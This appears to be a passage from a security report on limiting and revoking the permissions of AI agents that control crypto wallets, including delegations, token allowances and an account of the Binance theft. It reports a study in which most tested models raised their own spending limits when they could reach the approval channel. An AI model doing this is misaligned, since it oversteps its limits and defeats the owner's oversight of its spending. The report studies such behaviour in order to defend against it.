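Delays also slow down honest people. Suppose a vault has 10 million USDC in a market that has become dangerous. The curator can immediately cut the market's limit to zero and withdraw whatever is available. But if no other approved market has room, the money will sit idle until the three-day wait for a new one ends. At 5% annual interest, that costs about 4,100 USDC, which is small compared with the possible loss from a bad market.

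Waiting does more harm when the fix is itself a protected change. If a hostile curator has managed to raise the fees or restrict deposits, then under Morpho's emergency instructions the new curator submits the correction through the same timelock. Three days is also too long for an agent that has to pay a new supplier today, or pay its debts through a new contract before a lender sells its collateral.

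An owner can weigh these costs with a rough calculation. A delay is worthwhile if

n × c × D < q × v × L

Here n is the number of additions a year, c is the cost of each day's wait, and D is the delay in days. The yearly chance of a malicious addition is q, the chance that somebody stops it during the delay is v, and the loss it would cause is L. With 12 additions a year, a cost of 200 USDC a day and a two-day delay, waiting costs 4,800 USDC a year. If the yearly chance of a malicious addition is 2%, the chance of stopping it is 50%, and the loss would be 1 million USDC, the delay saves an average of 10,000 USDC a year.

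The value of v matters most, because the delay achieves nothing if nobody is watching (v = 0). An owner who won't monitor pending changes would do better to add a guardian or tighten limits before lengthening the delay.

The best way to prepare for emergencies is to approve rescue actions in advance. For example, the owner can permit a second exchange with a small limit, or repayments to a lender the agent already uses. Skipping the delay for any addition labelled an emergency would be a mistake, because an attacker can use the same label.

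### Approval fatigue

Users often grant too much permission when prompts overwhelm them, according to earlier research cited in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026). Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial AI agents from two companies in May and June 2026, and found that four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, with no way to give approval in advance. The main alternative was to let another AI model review actions, which spared users the prompts but gave them little insight or control.

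The tests covered general-purpose agents, not wallets, and didn't measure how often people approved harmful requests. Still, payments illustrate the problem. If an agent makes 50 payments a day and each needs five minutes of careful checking, the owner would spend more than four hours a day on approvals. If the agent also asks for one new allowlist entry a month, that request will be one of about 1,500 prompts.

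Payments that the allowlist permits should go through without a prompt, up to their limits, so that the owner can focus on additions. MetaMask's Guard Mode comes close to this by prompting only for transactions outside the owner's rules, but overly strict rules would bring back constant prompts. Requests to add to the allowlist should also look different from routine confirmations.

Approvals can also fail when there are only a few of them. In February 2025, thieves took nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after legitimate signers approved a transaction without seeing what it would do. Deloitte Tohmatsu calls this blind signing and identifies the same weakness at Drift. BlockSec suggests that the change of council at Drift made the problem worse, because members expect more administrative requests during a change. More signatures help little if every signer relies on the same misleading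 screen. At least one signer should check the transaction on a separate device that shows its recipient, function and amounts in full.

### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

All of this assumes that the approver is someone other than the agent. In *I-HITL* (October 2026), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues found that most of the models they tested raised their own spending limit in at least one run when the models could reach the approval channel.

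A limit gives little protection if the agent can raise it, so approval must depend on something the agent can't read, control or imitate. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that when an agent may control the owner's computer, a service can't reliably tell the owner's approval from the agent's without a trusted device or other party beyond the agent's control. They also prove that such a device isn't enough in general, because the service must be able to verify that the approval key came from it.

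For a small wallet, the owner could approve additions on a phone the agent can't access, using an app that shows the exact change and keeps its key in the phone's secure hardware. A company could give the approval keys to staff who don't run the agent. The same separation should apply to vetoes and alerts, since a three-day delay doesn't help if the agent can hide the warning or cancel the owner's objection.

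## Reviewing and revoking permissions

Even a carefully approved permission can be wrong a year later, because the agent may have stopped using it or the contract may have changed hands. A *review* compares the permissions the owner granted with those the agent has used and those the owner would approve today.

| | Still justified | No longer justified |
|---|---|---|
| Used since the last review | Keep, but narrow it to what the agent needs | Revoke, and find out why the agent used it |
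| Not used | Revoke, unless it is a rescue route | Revoke |

Suppose an agent may trade up to 50,000 USDC a day through an exchange router but has traded no more than 6,000 on any day in the past three months. The owner could lower the limit to 10,000 without interfering with the agent's usual trading. However, permission to repay a loan through a second exchange may be worth keeping even if it goes unused for years. A permission that the agent uses but nobody can justify deserves the most attention. If the agent paid a supplier whose contract ended in June, it may have followed an old instruction or acted on a false invoice.

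### What the inventory has to contain

An owner can review only the permissions they know about, and the policy engine's allowlist shows only some of them. The rest are in several places:

| Permission | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Log-in sessions and API keys | Account settings at each wallet provider and exchange |
| Session keys | The smart account's contract |
| Token allowances | Each token's contract, on every blockchain the agent uses |
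| Delegations | The code attached to the wallet's address |
| Control over other accounts | The settings of those accounts |
| Open positions | The lending pools and exchanges that hold them |

For each permission, the inventory should list who approved it and why, when it was last used, the most money that could be lost through it, and who can revoke it. The owner should compile the inventory from the blockchain and the providers' records rather than from the agent's own list, because a hijacked agent could leave permissions out.

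ERC-20 tokens publish an `Approval` event whenever a holder sets an allowance, so software can find every spender a wallet has ever approved. The event shows the original amount, so the software must then query the token contract for the amount left. Control over other accounts is easier to miss than token allowances because the wallet itself holds no record of it.

### When to review, and when to let permissions expire

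A fixed schedule misses whatever happens between two dates, so some events should trigger a review immediately:

- an upgrade or a new module
- a change of owner or administrator
- a security incident at the approved service, at a company it relies on, or in the agent's own systems
- long disuse, such as 60 days without a transaction

After an incident, the owner may have to revoke access before anyone knows what went wrong. In early November 2026, Changpeng Zhao, the co-founder of Binance, warned of a possible security problem at SignalPlus, a trading software company. Binance and another exchange, Deribit, then removed API keys linked to SignalPlus (Smith, 2026, *Binance, Deribit Cut SignalPlus API Access After Security Warning*). Nobody had confirmed the cause or whether customers had lost anything. Removing the keys was still sensible, because a customer can replace a key after a false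 alarm but may not recover stolen money.

A permission with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, so its removal doesn't depend on somebody remembering to do a review. If an owner reviews permissions every 30 days, a permission that stops being useful on a random day lasts another 15 days on average, or 45 if the owner skips half the reviews at random. If the permission instead expires every seven days and the owner renews it only while the agent needs it, it lasts another three and a half days on average.

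Weekly expiry can cause approval fatigue, because twenty permissions would need more than 1,000 renewals a year. A 90-day expiry would cut that to about 80, so weekly expiry makes sense only for the most dangerous permissions.

Using a permission shouldn't renew it automatically, since a hijacked agent could keep it active with tiny payments. Expiry also shouldn't block withdrawals to the owner's own wallet, because that would leave deposits stranded. Some permissions, including ordinary ERC-20 allowances and EIP-7702 delegations, have no expiry date, so the owner needs software that cancels them on time.

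### How many approved contracts a thief could exploit

Ethereum records token allowances publicly, so researchers can study them on a large scale. *Approve Once, Regret Forever* (Ruaro, Gritti et al., USENIX Security 2025) looked for the kind of flaw behind the Rubic, Socket and LI.FI thefts, which lets an outsider make an approved contract call `transferFrom` with arguments the outsider has chosen. The paper estimated that thieves had taken more than $65 million this way since 2020.

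In one example, a customer named Alice lets a lending service take up to 100 of her tokens but offers only 10 for loans. The service's contract has a function that can call any address with any data, and its developer forgot to restrict who may use it. An attacker can use that function to take up to 100 of Alice's tokens. A review of her permissions would have shown that she had approved 90 more tokens than she offered.

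The researchers examined 424,676 Ethereum contracts that had received ERC-20 approvals at some point. Their program, OSPREY, works roughly as follows:

1. It finds contracts with allowances and identifies holders who could lose tokens, or simulates one.
2. It analyses each contract with symbols in place of actual inputs, to work out which inputs lead to an outgoing call and how much of that call an attacker could control.
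3. If the contract has to deal with another contract along the way, OSPREY writes one that gives the required responses.
4. It tries to build a complete attack and run it as a test.

Earlier tools looked for calls in which an attacker controls every detail. Ruaro and colleagues point out that partial control can be enough for an attack, and that even full control is harmless if nobody has given the contract an allowance.

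| Result | Number | Share of contracts examined |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts examined | 424,676 | 100% |
| Potentially vulnerable | 32,582 | 7.7% |
| OSPREY built a working attack | 410 | 0.1% |

The 410 contracts put about $3.4 million at risk. A separate search among contracts approved to move NFTs found 18 more that an attacker could exploit.

Some of the other 32,000 or so contracts are probably false alarms, while others may be open to attacks that OSPREY couldn't build. One bad module, such as LI.FI's, can also change the $3.4 million figure overnight. The search covered only one kind of flaw on one blockchain, so it wouldn't have found a service like Bitmor, where thieves took over the operator's wallet.

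Most old allowances are therefore probably harmless today, but an owner has no easy way to tell which ones. Cancelling an unused allowance costs only a small network fee and, as Ruaro and colleagues note, needs no help from the approved service. It works even if the company behind the service has disappeared or, like Ekubo, can't repair its contracts.

### Who avoided the SwapNet theft

The January 2026 theft through SwapNet came after the study and involved no AI agent, but it relied on the same kind of flaw. SwapNet also handled trades for customers of its partner Matcha Meta, a trading site. Matcha offered one-time approvals, which protected the customers who used them by leaving SwapNet's router with no allowance. Customers who had turned these off and approved the router directly were exposed, because the router's allowance remained after their trades.

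Both groups used the same site and could have traded through the same router. An agent's owner may not hear about a partner's flaw in time, but can require the agent to approve only the exact amount each transaction needs. Exact approvals also protected Rainbow's and Zeal's customers in the Socket theft.

### Whether users can change their minds

In their July 2026 survey of permission systems for AI agents, Michael and Roesner looked at whether users can change a permission after granting it. They started with 30 research proposals and kept the 21 that described a concrete way for individual users to set permissions. Of those, eight had passed peer review, 12 were preprints and one was an open-source project without a paper. For each, they recorded how users state a permission and how the system turns it into a rule and enforces it.

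Few of the research systems let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted, but the five commercial agents generally did. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, where the researchers found no way to set permissions for its remote browser.

This gap matters because some research systems reuse a user's earlier answers. IsolateGPT and GAAP ask the user about an action and then apply the answer to later requests. Another system predicts what a user would allow from a few past decisions. In a wallet built this way, a hasty "yes" to one payment could become a standing permission, which the owner would need to be able to find and withdraw.

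The survey doesn't show how often people use the controls they have. Changing a setting in an AI agent wouldn't cancel a token allowance.

### Revoking each kind of permission

An agent can hold several kinds of permission at once, and revoking one often leaves the others in place.

| Permission | Who can revoke it | How long it takes | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider session or API key | The owner or the provider | Seconds to minutes | Signed transactions, blockchain permissions, open positions |
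| Session key | The smart account's owner; a provider can also refuse its requests | Seconds on a server, usually a minute or so on Ethereum | Allowances the agent granted with the key |
| Token allowance | The token holder | One call for each token and spender | Signed approvals that nobody has used yet |
| EIP-7702 delegation | Whoever controls the wallet's original key | One transaction, plus the time needed to sign it | Allowances and rights the agent granted through the delegation |
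| Open position | The owner, if the market or borrower can pay | Minutes to months | Losses already made |

A holder cancels an allowance by calling `approve` again with an amount of zero. Some tokens also accept a *permit*, a signed message that lets the spender set up the allowance later. Setting the allowance to zero doesn't cancel an unused permit, so anyone who has the message can restore the allowance until the permit's deadline passes.

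Permit2, a contract from the exchange Uniswap, makes allowances harder to count. The holder gives Permit2 an allowance in the token's contract, and Permit2 keeps its own record of which services may draw on it. An inventory that checked only the token's contract would list one spender even if a dozen services could take the money. In an emergency, though, the arrangement helps, because cancelling Permit2's allowance cuts off all of those services for that token.

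An EIP-7702 delegation stays in force until the owner signs a new authorisation with the wallet's key. To remove the delegation, the owner signs an authorisation that names the zero address, which has no code.

Revoking an agent's access doesn't close its open positions, and can make them riskier. If the agent has borrowed against ether and the price falls, someone has to add collateral or repay part of the loan before the lender sells the ether. The owner should decide who will do this before revoking access.

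### What to revoke first

If one person has to revoke several permissions, starting with the most dangerous isn't always best. Let λ be the expected loss per minute while a permission stays open, and t the minutes needed to revoke it. Doing task 1 before task 2 adds λ₂ × t₁ to the loss, because the second permission stays open while the person works on the first. The reverse order adds λ₁ × t₂. So task 1 should come first if

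λ₁ / t₁ > λ₂ / t₂

| Permission | Expected loss per minute, in USDC | Minutes to revoke | Loss divided by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider session | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Token allowance | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| Delegation | 3,000 | 10 | 300 |

In the order shown, the expected loss is 44,000 USDC. If the owner started with the delegation because it loses the most per minute, the expected loss would be 65,000 USDC. With two people, one could start on the delegation immediately while the other handled the rest, reducing the expected loss to 35,000 USDC.

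The formula assumes that a revoked permission stays revoked. An attacker who can still obtain signatures can simply grant it again, so the owner has to close that route first. A sensible order is therefore:

1. Cut off the agent, and any employee account that may be compromised, from the signing system. Keep a separate way for the owner to sign.
2. Clear any delegations. If this needs several signers, contact them while someone else does the first step.
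3. Cancel the token allowances or move the tokens to a clean wallet, whichever takes fewer transactions.
4. Close the open positions or hand them to someone else, with the proceeds going to the clean wallet.
5. Check on the blockchain that each permission has gone.

Moving the tokens to a new wallet is often quicker than revoking allowances, because one transfer protects the whole balance of a token from every spender. But the old wallet's allowances remain, so a spender could take any tokens that arrive there later. The owner also has to tell customers and suppliers to stop paying into the old wallet.

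If the wallet's private key may have leaked, revoking permissions isn't enough because the thief can keep granting new ones. The owner then has to move everything to a wallet with a new key.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.34 billion from Binance, probably the largest cryptocurrency theft so far. The money was in hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw. Like many agent wallets, these relied on a signing service that was supposed to check each request before signing it, although no AI agent controlled them.

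In June a Binance engineer installed software that the attackers had tampered with, and Binance replaced his computer and changed the affected credentials, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). The attackers returned in September by tricking another employee with a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June and held a token that allowed him to deploy software, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). Nine days later the attackers deployed the software that launched the theft.

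Replacing credentials protects against copies that a thief already has, but after the June incident it was also worth asking whether the engineer needed such a powerful token on his computer. A token that expired daily might also have helped, although attackers who controlled his computer could perhaps have obtained a new one.

On Ethereum, the attackers had the signing service authorise a delegation from a large wallet, Binance 14, to a sweeper contract they had written. The signed authorisation specified the blockchain, the contract's address and a nonce, a counter that rises as the wallet sends transactions. It contained no recipient or amount for a rule to check. According to Crypto Valley Journal, Binance 14 was so busy that the attackers couldn't predict the counter's value. They submitted 50 signed authorisations with successive values, and one matched.

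The times of the first and last transfers and the revocation come from Finance.ua's account of Binance's report. Most of the other times in this table come from the analytics firms TRM Labs and Elliptic, as cited by Crypto Valley Journal. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five wallets send 233.46 million XRP to the attackers |
| Shortly after 20:10 | Wallets on Solana and Optimism follow |
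| 20:20 | A wallet sends 18,270 bitcoin |
| 20:20:59 | The attackers submit the 50 authorisations |
| 20:24:23 | The sweeper takes about $2.5 billion from Binance 14 |
| 20:41, 21:04 and 22:39 | The sweeper takes newly arrived money |
| 23:56 | The network confirms the last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ETH |
| 00:10 on 30 October | Binance clears the delegation |

Binance suspended withdrawals during this period, but that only stopped requests to its own systems. The delegation was on Ethereum and kept working for about three hours and 49 minutes. According to Finance.ua, neither suspending withdrawals nor switching off the hot wallet services cancelled the delegation. Finance.ua doesn't give the time of the suspension. Binance also suspended deposits, according to its *Security Incident Update*, but an exchange can't stop people from sending money to an address they already have.

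Help Net Security reports that one transfer went through after Binance had cleared the delegation. The timeline above, with the last transfer at 23:56 and the revocation at 00:10, is better supported because Binance's times match the analysts' record of the sweeps. The attackers had broadcast the last transfer earlier and it then waited for confirmation, which may explain the confusion.

Recognising the delegation seems to have been relatively easy. FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a translation of an analysis by the security company Blockaid, reports that Blockaid's software raised an alert within two minutes and identified the delegation within 11. Blockaid has an interest in advertising its speed, but anyone who looked up the wallet could see the delegation.

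Binance could not revoke the permission with a single key. Several parties each held a share of the signing power and had to work together, and Binance had to prepare a special procedure, according to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026). Splitting a key makes it harder to steal, but in this case it also slowed the revocation. Binance presumably faced further delay because it needed a signature while it was shutting down the compromised signing service that normally produced them.

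### How much a faster revocation could have saved

The delegation explains only part of the loss. Protos notes that the attackers used it mainly for convenience, since they could already sign with Binance 14's key. Another Ethereum wallet, Binance 16, lost its money through ordinary signed transfers, and so did the wallets on other blockchains. TRM Labs concludes that Binance's signing system signed the attackers' transactions.

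TRM's total is $6.36 billion, slightly more than Binance's. Combined with Elliptic's figure for Binance 16, it gives a rough breakdown:

| Part of the loss | Amount | Could a faster revocation have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchains other than Ethereum | $2.57 billion | No |
| Binance 16 | $0.17 billion | No |
| First sweep of Binance 14 | $2.5 billion | Only within about three and a half minutes |
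| Remaining losses on Ethereum | About $1.1 billion | Possibly |

The last row includes 823 million USDC from a separate smart account that accepted instructions from Binance 14. Even if all of the $1.1 billion depended on the delegation, revoking it promptly after the first sweep would have saved at most about 18% of the total. Revocation would have saved much less if the attackers could still get the signing service to sign transfers, so Binance also had to cut off their access to that service.

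It is also unclear whether Binance 14 could be safe again. Binance found no evidence that a private key had leaked, but Blockaid concluded that one had. If no key leaked, the wallet became safe once Binance had cleared the delegation and secured the signing service. If one did, the thieves could create a new delegation at any time, and Binance should never use the wallet again.

TRM advises exchanges to reject delegations they don't expect and to treat a request for many authorisations at once as a sign of an attack. It also recommends that they approve and test a revocation process in advance. Rejecting the unexpected delegations could have prevented far more of the loss from Binance 14 than revoking them quickly, provided the check ran somewhere the attackers couldn't bypass it.

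Preparing a revocation in advance is hard for a busy wallet, because the authorisation that clears a delegation must match the account's nonce exactly, and the nonce changes with every transaction the wallet sends. The owner of a quiet wallet could keep a signed revocation in a safe and replace it after each transaction, but the operator of a busy wallet needs signers who can sign a new revocation quickly.

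### What an operator can measure

An operator can track how many permissions go unused. For each one, the unused amount is

amount granted − most the agent used at any one time in the past 90 days

For an unlimited allowance, the amount granted is the wallet's largest balance in that period. If an agent with an unlimited allowance trades 2,000 USDC at a time from a wallet that has held up to 80,000, the unused amount is 78,000. Adding up the unused amounts for all permissions would count the same money several times, so it is better to rank the permissions by unused amount and start with the largest.

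Operators should count a permission's age from the last time somebody confirmed that the agent needed it, not from when it was created. They should also check the oldest permissions individually, along with how much money each lets the agent access, because an average can hide them. If 39 permissions are a week old and one is three years old, the average age is only about five weeks.

Operators can best measure how long it takes to revoke a permission by running a drill. The operator sets up a harmless delegation and an allowance on a wallet that has the same signers as the real one but holds little money, then raises an unannounced alert. The revocation time runs from the alert until the blockchain shows that both permissions have been revoked. Recording when somebody saw the alert, when they decided to act and when the last signer signed will show how long each step took. At least one drill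 should take place at night with a signer missing, and another with the normal signing system switched off.

The benefit of faster revocation depends on the permission. If an agent has a limit of 50,000 USDC that refills by 10,000 a day, cutting the revocation time from four hours to ten minutes lowers the worst-case loss from 51,667 to 50,069 USDC, so lowering the limit would help far more. But if a wallet with a malicious delegation receives 100,000 USDC an hour from customers, the same cut in revocation time reduces the loss of new deposits from 400,000 to about 17,000 USDC.
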